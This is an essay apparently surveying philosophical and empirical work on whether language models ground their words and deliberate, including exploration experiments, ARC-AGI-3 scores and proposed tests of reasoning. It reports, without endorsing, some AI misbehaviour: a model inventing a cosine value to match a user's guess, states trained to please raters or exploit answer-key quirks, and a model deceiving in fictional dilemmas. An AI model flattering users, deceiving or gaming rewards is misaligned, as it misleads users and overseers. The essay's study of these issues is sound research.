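They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. Linking the word "apple" to an internal image of an apple connects two representations but doesn't explain what makes the image about apples. Harnad replied that he had instead meant the ability to recognise and manipulate actual apples. That ability involves the world, so the disagreement is about whether anything less is enough.

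Coelho Mollo and Millière think it will, if an internal state meets two conditions:

1. It carries information about something in the world, perhaps through a long chain of causes.
2. Evolution, learning or training kept the state because carrying that information was useful.

The second condition gives the state a function, in the sense that a heart's function is to pump blood. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that isn't their function. Animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood. A function makes error possible, since a state that is supposed to track something can misrepresent it. The ink on the paper fails this condition because nothing kept the pattern for its resemblance to Lisbon.

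Language models meet the first condition through the people who wrote the text. Most people know about enriched uranium only from what others have said, but their thoughts are still about uranium. For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively suggest that learning to predict text may sometimes be enough. The same situation can be described in many ways, so a network can often predict text better by representing the situation than by memorising descriptions. They think this is most plausible in narrow domains such as Othello. Their main argument is that companies later train models to give accurate answers, and whether an answer is accurate depends on what the world is like.

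Whether this works depends on what the reward responds to. When people rate a model's answers, an answer scores well if the raters believe it. A state that tracks the raters' beliefs will do as well as one that tracks the truth, and better wherever the raters are wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière say, correctly, that a model can make mistakes and still have states whose function is to track facts. But a particular state might instead have the function of pleasing people. They think it is misguided to worry about exactly what a state represents in such cases, but for a chatbot the difference matters in practice, as when Claude worked backwards from a user's guess to invent a value for a cosine.

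Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does not rely on a human rater, so in mathematics it favors internal states that help the model get the right answer. This is the clearest case of training that selects for tracking facts. But someone could accept that a model tracks facts about prime numbers and still deny that it tracks any facts about rivers. Programming falls between mathematics and the physical world, because the reward depends on what happens when a real computer runs the code.

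For physical questions, the checking program needs an answer key. If a key has 1,000 answers about chemistry and 20 are wrong, a model that always gives the true answer will score 98%, while one that reproduces the key will score 100%. Training therefore favours the key's answer wherever it differs from the truth. Still, the key is mostly right because chemists measured things. If ethanol boiled at 90°C rather than about 78°C, the key would list 90°C, and training would have rewarded that answer. The model's internal state therefore depends on ethanol through chemists and their records, much as a schoolchild's knowledge of boiling points does.

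So the argument extends to physical matters, but with a weaker link to the world. A chemist who doubts the figure for ethanol's boiling point can measure it, while a model with no instruments and no access to new results can only consult what it has already learned. Training also rewards only the final answer, so it will keep an internal state that exploits a quirk of the questions as readily as one that tracks chemistry. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out which kind it has.

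Giving a language model a robot body doesn't automatically strengthen the link between its words and the world. In SayCan, a language model broke spoken instructions into steps that a robot could carry out, but the model's training didn't take into account whether the robot succeeded. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the robot added nothing to the grounding of the model's words. A later system, RT-2, differs because its training also covered the robot's actions, so its internal states had to help the robot reach its goals. In a later Brains Blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière give Google's Gemini Robotics as a more recent example.

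One reader commented on the post that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that adding more causes changes nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière can agree with most of this. They compare a model's states to the neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges, which represent edges but don't understand them. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what such grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Deliberation requires it, because a system can't compare two outcomes unless something in it stands for them, but having states that stand for things doesn't make a system compare them.

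### Reckoning and judgment

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, asked for much more in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He used the word "reckoning" for what computers do, which is to calculate with representations, and he thought they often do it far better than people. Following the philosopher John Haugeland, who complained that computers don't give a damn, Smith held that judgment requires a system to care whether it has got the world right. The system must also take its representations to be about a world that exists independently of them.

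Suppose a hospital monitor indicates that a patient's heart has stopped while the patient is sitting up and talking. A system that only reckons will calculate the right dose of adrenaline from the reading. A nurse will look at the patient and reattach the loose wire. She knows that the reading is supposed to be about the patient, so she disregards it when it conflicts with what she sees.

The replies to Harnad don't refute Smith's view. The word "heart" on the monitor refers to a heart, and engineers designed the sensor to track one, but the monitor doesn't hold itself accountable to anything. If deliberation requires judgment in Smith's sense, then referential grounding isn't enough for it.

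Researchers can test part of this demand, because it concerns behaviour. A system that answers to the world should give up its own account when the evidence contradicts it. In Mouseli and Moayedi's file-moving experiment, Qwen3-8B usually followed the swapped reasoning even though the messages it had been given contradicted it. That was a small model, and a better one might well catch the contradiction. Smith would then say that correcting an error isn't the same as caring about the truth, and it's hard to see what experiment could show whether a system cares. An indifferent nurse who always checked the wire would be just as useful to the patient as one who cared.

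### Collins on closed and open problems

Harry Collins, a sociologist who spent decades studying physicists, argues that what language models lack is found in groups rather than individual minds. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, he distinguishes work in a closed space from work that still has to settle what counts as data. A closed space has clean data, an agreed model or fixed rules, and machines can surpass people there. Chess, Go and mathematical problems are closed, and so is much of molecular biology, which he calls "hypernormal" because its practitioners no longer disagree about the basic entities and procedures.

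Collins illustrates the difference with BACON, a program whose supporters in the 1980s credited it with rediscovering Kepler's laws. BACON found a pattern in figures that already fitted those laws, whereas Kepler had to decide which observations to trust and what to look for in them. Collins argues that scientists make such decisions as members of a community, which invents new language for unforeseen problems. A language belongs to the people who speak it, and a newcomer learns it by spending time with them.

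In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) argue that experts rely on tacit knowledge to decide which papers to pursue. Experts acquire this knowledge mostly by talking to one another, so a model trained on publications misses it. Collins once sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. A physics professor had written it, and one respondent called it professionally done, but they all declined to pursue it. They had never heard of the journal or the author, the citations stayed within a small circle, and the style was typical of crank papers against relativity.

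Much of that list is less tacit than it sounds. A model with a search engine can look up an author's record and a journal's citations. Collins and Thorne answer that no one could say in advance how much self-citation is too much, but language models rarely work from fixed thresholds. Scientists could also record their conversations. Collins and Thorne write that models "cannot or do not currently" have access to conversation, but only the first would be a lasting limit.

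Collins classes mathematics as closed, which protects his argument from the proofs of 2026. This classification is fair for checking a proof, where the rules are fixed, but less fair for finding one. To prove the Riemann hypothesis, Claude and Alpöge needed a substitute for a concept that had no counterpart among whole numbers. If mathematicians adopt that substitute and name it, a model will have contributed to their language without taking part in their face-to-face discussions.

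Some evidence suggests that models do worse on open problems. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that models had generated from the scientists' own papers. The models did worst in fields with competing approaches and changing theories. None of them spontaneously proposed that an effect might not exist, which people did more freely. However, the scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own, which could have lowered the scores in fields where people disagree. Reasoning models explored a wider range of ideas than other models, so the limitation may not be permanent.

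*LLMs can't jump* (2026), a position paper from Google DeepMind, goes further and claims that the structure of language models prevents them from leaping to new explanations, though it grants that they have mastered finding patterns and checking deductions. Its example is Einstein, who used thought experiments to connect abstract symbols with physical sensation. But Einstein's example doesn't show that this is the only way to reach a new axiom.

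### Which of these views could an experiment test?

These accounts differ in whether a system can be partly grounded, and in what they lead us to expect:

| What grounding or thought requires | Does it come in degrees? | What an experiment could check |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contact through the senses (Harnad) | Partly: a system can have more or fewer grounded words, but needs a minimum set | Whether a robot can recognise and handle what it talks about |
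| More than linguistic form (the octopus) | No | In the original version, whether text-only systems fail at practical questions |
| Membership of a language community (Mandelkern and Linzen) | Mostly no, though membership has unclear cases | Nothing about how well a model reasons |
| A history of selection (Coelho Mollo and Millière) | Yes, domain by domain | Whether altering a state changes what the model does about the thing it tracks |
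| Commitment to the world (Smith) | Different in kind from reckoning | Whether a system drops its own account when the evidence contradicts it |
| Membership of an expert group (Collins) | Yes | Whether models do worse where experts have written little down |

Collins and Thorne have tried to test their own view. In 2023, ChatGPT failed a version of the Monty Hall problem, a famous game-show puzzle, altered so that the standard answer made no sense. Later models got it right. Collins and Thorne attribute this to what people had since written about the failure, or to engineers' manual corrections, rather than to better reasoning. They then invented a new variant, on which people and models gave starkly different answers, and predicted that models would soon catch up in the same way.

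This explanation fits both failure and success, but it implies that models should improve only on variants that people have discussed in public. Someone could write a hundred variants, publish half of them with commentary, keep the rest private, and test models released a year later on all of them. If the models improved equally on both halves, Collins and Thorne would be wrong about the cause.

Tests that use only conversation are less promising for measuring grounding itself. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) asked models to build a meaning for an invented word, "kluben". A good answer shows that a model is skilled with words, which nobody disputes.

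Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that referential grounding is the kind that matters for language models, but argues that the problem remains unsolved. Researchers can at least test Coelho Mollo and Millière's account by intervening on the network. In their post, they say a good theory of what a network's states represent should help predict what happens when researchers alter them. It does for Othello-GPT. To run this test on a large model's beliefs about ethanol, researchers would have to find the relevant state, change it, and see whether the model also changed its advice on how to distil a mixture or how hot to set the flask. They might also find a state that tracks something no human word describes. Coelho Mollo and Millière take this possibility seriously, because a model's training is so unlike a human life that the model may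 divide up the world differently.

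## When models act and get feedback, does it shape their deliberation?

The octopus on the telegraph cable might have learned something about coconuts if the castaways had told it where their shots landed. Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks understanding comes from this kind of correction. An agent predicts what its action will lead to, sees what happens and adjusts. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in September 2025, Sutton said language models learn instead from records of what people have done. In his view, they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

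### Learning from experience

Sutton helped invent temporal-difference learning, a method that turns surprise into a number. The agent keeps an estimate, V(s), of the reward it can expect from situation s onwards. After each step it calculates

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s),

where r is any reward it has just received and s′ is the new situation. Suppose a chess program gives itself a 50% chance of winning, captures a knight and now puts its chances at 70%. Then δ is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and the program becomes more likely to make such captures, long before the game is over. If the capture leads into a trap, δ is negative and the program becomes less likely to repeat it.

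Sutton argues that nothing like this happens in a language model while people are using it. Patel pointed out that a model will predict a user's reply if asked. Sutton answered that the model wouldn't be surprised by a different reply and wouldn't change because of it. Patel also mentioned models that notice a wrong approach in the middle of a maths problem and start again, but this didn't persuade Sutton. He treats mathematics as a special case, because a system can calculate mathematical consequences but has to learn the consequences of acting in the physical world, so the proofs of 2026 don't count against his argument.

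In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predicted that a new generation of agents would reach superhuman ability by learning mostly from experience. Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning, so he now has a commercial interest in the argument. He estimates that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence (Sequoia Capital, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*).

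In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, Gopnik (2026) makes a related case through three stories, about a golem, stone soup and a digital child. In the soup story, travellers claim to make soup from a stone, but the villagers supply everything that gives it flavour. Gopnik, a psychologist who studies how children learn, has long argued that language models pass on what people have already found out, much as libraries do. Small children find things out by experimenting. A toddler who drops a spoon from her high chair ten times, without being told to, is learning how spoons behave.

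Patel objected that people also learn a great deal by imitation. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare the meat safely. Each generation has to copy its elders and make small improvements. Sutton agreed, but called this a small addition to the trial and error that people share with squirrels.

Sutton's argument is strongest on lasting learning, because a language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. But a model could revise its plan during a task without new weights, because the results of its actions become part of the text it reads. His complaint that language models have no goal also fits reasoning models poorly, since their training rewards correct answers. Experiments are needed to show whether models actually revise their plans after unexpected results.

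### Knowing which button to press

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, put Google's small Gemma 2 models in an imaginary room with coloured buttons. Each button gives a random reward around its own hidden average, and the model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can. A player who settles for the first decent button may never find the best one, so it is worth using some presses to try the others.

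A standard method called upper confidence bound, or UCB, does this by giving each button a score. In a common version, the score is

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the total number of presses and n is the number of times the player has pressed this button. Suppose that after eight presses, green has paid 0.4 on average over six presses and red has paid 0.1 over two. Green scores 0.4 + 0.83 = 1.23 and red scores 0.1 + 1.44 = 1.54, so the method presses red, because two disappointing presses are weak evidence. A button that nobody has pressed gets an unlimited score, so the method tries every button before it repeats one.

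The researchers told the largest model, which has 27 billion weights, to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. It calculated the correct button 87% of the time, but after a correct calculation, it pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases (64% according to the paper's introduction), it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried, even though it had worked out that it should try something new. Models also ignored the look-ahead they wrote in four-in-a-row, but this failure is clearer because the researchers had told the model to follow its calculation.

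With ten buttons, the 27-billion-parameter model tried about 65% of them on average when it wrote out its reasoning, and only 25% when it didn't. When the researchers had it try every button at the start, it did almost as well as UCB. This suggests that it could use the evidence it had but seldom looked for more, which fits Gopnik's contrast between AI models and children rather well.

Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models by reinforcement learning, using the rewards from the buttons. The smallest, with 2 billion weights, tried about 40% of ten buttons before training and about 50% afterwards. An extra reward for pressing new buttons raised this to 70%. Before training, the same model often copied whichever action appeared most frequently in its history, even a bad one. When the history contained few repetitions, training reduced this copying from 70% to 35% of choices.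 The model trained without written reasoning barely matched the untrained model with written reasoning.

The researchers conclude that training narrows the gap between knowing and doing. However, they measured the gap in the 27-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller ones, so their evidence mostly shows that the trained models explored more and got more reward. None of the Gemma 2 models is a reasoning model, and all are very small by 2026 standards. The experiment still shows that a model can write a correct argument and not take the action it recommends, and that feedback from acting can reduce this problem.

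### Worlds without instructions

The buttons require a player to revise a number, such as the average payout of the red one. Revising a theory of how something works is harder. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests this second kind of revision with a procedure called WorldTest. A player first explores a small world, without a goal or reward, for as long as it chooses, and can reset the world to its starting state. It then gets a task that depends on how that world works.

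Their set of such worlds, AutumnBench, contains 43 grids of coloured squares with hidden rules, including simulations of growing plants and the game of Nim. Each comes with three tasks:

- predicting the hidden part of a scene, by choosing from six options
- reaching a target arrangement through a series of actions
- noticing when one of the world's rules has changed, and saying at which step it happened.

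The task with the changed rule is the most direct test of surprise, because a player can only solve it by expecting one thing and noticing that something else happened.

Warrier and colleagues compared 517 people with five reasoning models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People did better on every kind of task, but the scoring favored them. Twenty people attempted each problem, and the researchers used the 80th percentile of their scores to represent an engaged person. On a problem marked simply right or wrong, the human score was therefore perfect if as few as five of the 20 succeeded, while each model had a single attempt.

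The differences in how people and models explored are more informative. People used about an eighth of their actions to reset the world and another eighth to wait and see what would happen. No model used more than 7% of its actions for the two combined, and Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had done before, as a scientist repeats an experiment with one thing changed. Models did this much less.

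The models' traces also show a failure that Sutton would have predicted. In some traces, a model noticed that what it saw in the test contradicted a rule it had learned while exploring, but still used the old rule to answer. Warrier and colleagues don't say how often this happened, so we can't attribute the whole gap to it. But these cases show that a model can note evidence against a rule without acting on it.

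### ARC-AGI-3

Newer models did very differently on a similar test. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, is a set of 135 small puzzle games that come without instructions or a stated goal. The player has to find out what the controls do, guess what counts as winning, and apply what it has learned to later levels, which often add new rules. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so aimless experimenting lowers the score.

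In May, the leading models could hardly play the ARC-AGI-3 games. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, examined 160 of their attempts. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough that the mistake didn't matter. The next level required pushing objects into place, and Opus held on to a version of its old theory and never recovered. In other games, models noticed that something on the screen looked like Tetris or Breakout and kept playing by that game's rules.

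In July, OpenAI found that the test setup caused part of the problem. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past actions and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories, the score of its GPT-5.6 Sol model nearly tripled.

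| 2026 | Model | What it kept between moves | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | Actions and notes | Unpublished | 0.18% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | Actions and notes | Unpublished | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Actions and notes | Public | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Its reasoning as well | Public | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Notes it chose to keep | Unpublished | 62.7% |
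| September | GPT-6 Astra | Its reasoning as well | Unpublished | 99.9% |

For comparison, OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. GPT-6 Astra's results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With its reasoning kept, Astra used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who had completed them. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100%.

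Comparing the two set-ups gives a rough causal test of whether earlier deliberation matters. At the same reasoning setting ("high"), Astra scored 54.8% when it had only its notes and 99.9% when it also kept its reasoning. The second set-up also summarised long histories, so the improvement may not be due only to the kept reasoning. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in that set-up, compared with 35.2% in the notes-only one. So what it carried over from earlier moves seems to have mattered more than how long it reasoned before each new move.

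To succeed in these games, players usually have to revise their views after a surprise, because their early guesses about the controls are often wrong. Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. It wrote down the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and its unfinished plans in a compact code of its own. In a separate set-up that let it run programs, it began a maze game with guards by writing a program to find its way. It added rules for combat and then for moving guards, and it wrote another program to check its predictions against what had happened.

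This is very close to the cycle that Sutton described, and it is hard to reconcile with his statement that language models make no changes in response to what happens. He could still reply that the learning doesn't last. Astra's weights were the same after the last game as before the first, and what it worked out about the guards is lost unless someone saves the text. That is a serious limitation for an employee, but it isn't a reason to deny that the model deliberated about the game while playing it. A person with severe amnesia can think carefully about a chess position she will soon forget.

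People can also build the checking into the software around a model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Retrodict, which has to show that a proposed rule would have predicted everything recorded so far before it can make another move based on that rule. Such a requirement might have kept Opus from adopting its teleporting theory, or at least from holding on to it after the evidence contradicted it. Another system, Tycho, can have a working model of the game built as a program and tested for errors, and it scored 100% on the public games. In these systems, some of the credit for revising a belief belongs to the programmers who required it.

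Gary Marcus, who has long campaigned for AI with explicit models of the world, was pleased by Astra's notes. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he accepts that the system builds and uses symbolic world models, and asks how robust the ability is. He expects it to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. ARC Prize itself points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals. In such a game, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so one unexpected result is enough to refute a theory. A doctor whose patient gets worse on a drug can't be nearly as sure that the drug was the wrong choice.

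### Patients, robots and long jobs

Diagnosis is a good place to look for this harder kind of revision. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* describes a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

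This is much more demanding than an exam question that lists every symptom, because the model has to choose what to ask. In the version that Microsoft's researchers described in 2025, a language model played a panel of doctors. One kept a ranked list of possible diagnoses and updated it after each finding, while another looked for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The model was therefore supposed to reconsider its diagnoses at every step, and hard cases are often hard because the obvious diagnosis is wrong. But the accuracy figures don't show how often the system changed its mind. It could also do well by suspecting the right disease early and ordering tests that confirmed it. To tell whether revision helped, researchers would have to count the cases in which an unexpected result overturned the leading diagnosis, and see how often the system was right in those cases.

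Robots get more physical feedback. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. A robot that loses its grip on something has to notice and try again, so revision probably helps. But a robot can also succeed by getting everything right the first time, and the 61% success rate doesn't separate those successes from recoveries. A simulator also leaves out much of what goes wrong with real hands and floors.

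In software, models now work for long stretches without help. METR measures this by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that the horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

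If fatal mistakes came at a constant rate, a horizon of one hour would mean a 50% chance of failure in each hour's worth of work. A horizon of 27 hours would mean about 2.5%. An agent could reach the longer horizon by making fewer mistakes or by repairing more of them, and we can't tell which from the horizon alone. But long programs almost never work the first time, so an agent that finishes one has almost certainly dealt with many error messages and failed tests. Most of these are small surprises, such as a misspelled name or a missing file, that don't change the overall plan. METR's 27-hour figure also comes from tasks with checkable answers, where an agent can often find out for itself that something is wrong.

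Ordinary office work gives less of this feedback. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. This fits Sutton's "big world hypothesis" that the world is too large and varied for anyone to teach an agent everything in advance. A new employee spends months learning the habits of particular colleagues and clients, while a model with fixed weights can learn them only through its notes. The models may also have fallen short for other reasons, such as poor judgement about what matters in a report.

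### Do stated principles change conduct?

Gemma's failure to press the button it had recommended would be more worrying if the subject were ethics. A model might explain well why it is wrong to deceive a customer, and then deceive one. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026), researchers at Anthropic used older Claude models to test whether such explanations affect what a model does.

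Researchers trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Its own misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a test that put it in fictional dilemmas, although the training had been about other people's choices. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training a model directly on cases resembling the test improved its results on that test but not on separate audits of its behaviour.

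The result is evidence that a model's advice and its conduct are at least partly connected. If advice were only a style of writing, practice in giving it probably wouldn't improve the model's conduct. But the result doesn't show that the model consults its principles before it acts. The training may instead have strengthened a general disposition that produces both good advice and good behaviour. These two explanations are hard to tell apart in people too. A boy who has to explain to his little brother why hitting is wrong may hit less afterwards because he has grasped the reason, or because he has started to think of himself as the responsible one.

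Such training also doesn't work reliably. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He reported that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues' direct training on test-like cases is an example, and their training on advice is an exception that had to be found by experiment. So a principle that a model states sincerely in every conversation about ethics may have no effect on what it does when it is fixing a server, and nobody can tell from the statement alone whether it will.

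## What evidence would tell genuine deliberation from imitation?

Good answers and well-stated principles can come from very different processes. In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans became famous for answering arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. He was usually right, but only because he was watching the questioner, who relaxed slightly when the taps reached the right number. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. In *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), Melanie Mitchell treats the horse as a warning for AI research and recommends adapting the methods psychologists use to study babies and animals.

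### A machine that looks up every reply

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, describes an extreme case of this problem. Block imagines a team that writes out every conversation two people could type in an hour, keeps those in which the second speaker always makes sense, and stores them in a simple machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and types the next line. It does the same for the rest of the hour, each time matching the whole exchange so far.

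This machine would give a sensible reply to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, somebody on the team thought of that pun. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He doesn't require the process to be human, and he would count Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours.

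Nobody could build the machine. Block estimated that it would need to store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) gives a more detailed count. A judge who may type at most 85 words at a time, nearly all of them common, still has about 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs, and the machine would need an entry for each one at every point in the conversation. By comparison, the volume of the observable universe is about 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, and a Planck length is far smaller than an atom.

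Block replied that his lookup-table machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. But the size of the table matters to someone testing a real model, which has limited storage. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each can store 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, or one bit for about every five million pairs, so if it multiplies randomly chosen pairs correctly, it must be calculating the answers rather than looking them up.

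Correct answers to enough new questions can rule out a look-up table, but they leave open many other processes that a critic might call imitation. A pocket calculator, which doesn't deliberate, also passes this test.

McDermott also doubts that the table would be as stupid as a toaster. A program could fill it in by running a computer model of a mind on every possible input, and he argues that the table would then be an optimised version of that model, with as much claim to a mind. One could answer that any weighing of options happened while the program was filling in the table, not when the machine replies. The dispute is about how the replies were produced, which a judge can't learn by reading them.

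### Reasoning as search

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, want researchers to judge reasoning by its steps as well as its answers. They define reasoning as a search for a connection between the concepts in a question and the concepts in its answer, by way of intermediate ones. In symbols,

s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁), …, sₖ = fₖ(sₖ₋₁),

where x is the question, each s is an intermediate state and each f is a step. The search stops at the first state that passes a test, H(x, sₖ) = 1, for having reached the goal. Having several steps isn't enough. The choice of the next step and the moment of stopping must both depend on the states reached along the way.

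Nwadike and colleagues distinguish this from reciting a memorised text and from answering by association. A model asked where Sammy should go to be "where the people were" can choose "populated areas" because the words are related. Different models may also need different processes for the same problem. A model that has seen three school maths problems may have to reason about a new one, while a model that has seen 10,000 may solve it by habit.

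This definition is too broad, as a simple number game shows. A program starts with a whole number and repeatedly halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, until it reaches 1. Starting from 6 takes 8 steps, and starting from 7 takes 16. Each step depends on the number just reached, and so does the stopping point, so the program meets the formal condition. But it never chooses between options. Deliberation requires at least two candidates, and the system's predictions about what would follow from each must affect which one it picks.

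The definition may also be too strict. It excludes the chess network that looked ahead within a fixed number of layers, because that network does the same amount of computation for every position.

Nwadike and colleagues argue that reasoning doesn't require a world model. They think people who disagree are confusing the information a system has with the computation it performs. Mathematics, logic and many puzzles have explicit rules, so a system can reason about them without having learned how the physical world behaves.

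This is convincing for reasoning, but deliberation about an action needs some source of predictions. In chess or algebra, the rules supply them. An AI assistant that compares two drugs for a doctor has to predict what each drug will do. If its beliefs about the drugs are false, it will still deliberate, but it will choose badly. If it has no expectations about them, it has nothing to compare. So a faulty world model is a reason not to rely on a system's choices, but it doesn't prove that the deliberation was fake.

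### Scoring the steps

Nwadike and colleagues want any claim that a model reasons to be supported by at least a check of the individual steps. They propose two scores, the share of steps that are valid and the share of solutions in which every step is valid. These scores can differ widely. If each step has a 95% chance of being valid, independently of the others, the first score is 95%, but only 36% of 20-step solutions will have no invalid steps.

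A valid step may not have influenced the answer, so they also recommend altering steps that should matter and counting how often the answer changes as expected. Like the other causal tests described earlier, this can penalise a model for correcting a planted mistake. Researchers can avoid this by changing the question instead of the working. If a shop now has 13 boxes of pencils instead of 12, a careful reasoner should give a new answer.

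Another proposed score is a model's average accuracy when it is stopped after various numbers of tokens. Suppose a model gets 20% right after 100 tokens, 60% after 1,000 and 90% after 10,000. Its score is 57%. A model that has memorised 90% of the answers scores 90%, because it doesn't need the extra tokens. Accuracy that keeps rising over more tokens on harder problems would be more useful evidence of reasoning.

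### Seven features of intelligent work

Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, propose a standard for people and machines alike. They hold that intelligence consists in the process of attempting, failing and revising, and that a finished proof or painting is only a trace of it. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs. They are strongly equivalent to the extent that they share seven features:

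1. They make many attempts and revise them.
2. They return to the same material over time and build on earlier work.
3. They tolerate uncertainty and notice when a problem is badly posed.
4. They change course when the material they are working on resists.
5. They judge which problems and which moves are worth pursuing.
6. They answer to others, who can challenge how they see the problem.
7. The work changes them, and so changes how they approach the next problem.

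The features don't have to come from the same algorithm or the same kind of hardware. Richardson and colleagues find parts of the process even in honeybee swarms choosing a nest site and in slime moulds, which avoid areas where they have already left slime.

Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments, is an example of imitation. It predicts people's choices better than models designed for particular experiments, but it often keeps predicting those choices when researchers remove the instructions or make them misleading. A person without instructions wouldn't know what to do, so Centaur must be making its predictions in some other way.

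Richardson and colleagues rate nine kinds of AI system. In their view, reasoning models really do make and revise attempts on tasks hard enough to need written steps, but only appear to on easier tasks. Agents that use tools do respond to their material, they say, but no system decides which problem is worth solving, because a person always supplies the objective.

A system could lack most of the seven features and still weigh its options, because they describe a scientist's or artist's working life better than a single decision. For example, a pilot whose engine has failed might have half a minute to choose between turning back and landing in a field. She didn't choose the problem, nobody has time to challenge her, and she may never face anything like it again, but she is clearly deliberating when she compares the two landings.

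The standard also puts systems that keep notes at a disadvantage. Richardson and colleagues count a system as building on earlier work only if it retains the results itself rather than reading them back from a file. One of their tests therefore gives a solver the same problem again later, with its stored record removed. A person who loses her notebook still has her memory, but a model that loses its record may lose everything it had kept. The test is a fair way to find out whether the work changed the model, but a poor way to find out whether the model deliberated the first time.

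### Six tests and what could mislead them

Three of Richardson and colleagues' other tests can take place within a single session. The tester can give the solver a problem with too little information, add new information halfway through, or dispute its answer to see whether it deals with the objection or just gives in. The first row of the table below is the test that adds information halfway through, and the other rows draw on the experiments in earlier sections.

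| Test | What deliberation predicts | What imitation predicts | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a premise midway | The conclusion changes when it should and otherwise stays the same | The model keeps the usual conclusion, or changes it after any interruption | A memorised template can carry a new number through to the answer |
| Alter an internal belief | The model's words and actions shift together | Only one of them shifts | The change may damage the network or act directly on particular words |
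| Change the rules of a familiar world | Choices suit the new rules, perhaps after a few slips | Choices still suit the old rules | The training data may include the variant |
| Let the model choose what to observe | It picks the observation that best separates the remaining explanations | It picks the customary one | Customary checks are often the best ones |
| Compare a stated plan with later acts | Acts follow the plan unless new information gives a reason to depart from it | Acts have little to do with the plan | A model may follow a plan just because the text is in front of it |
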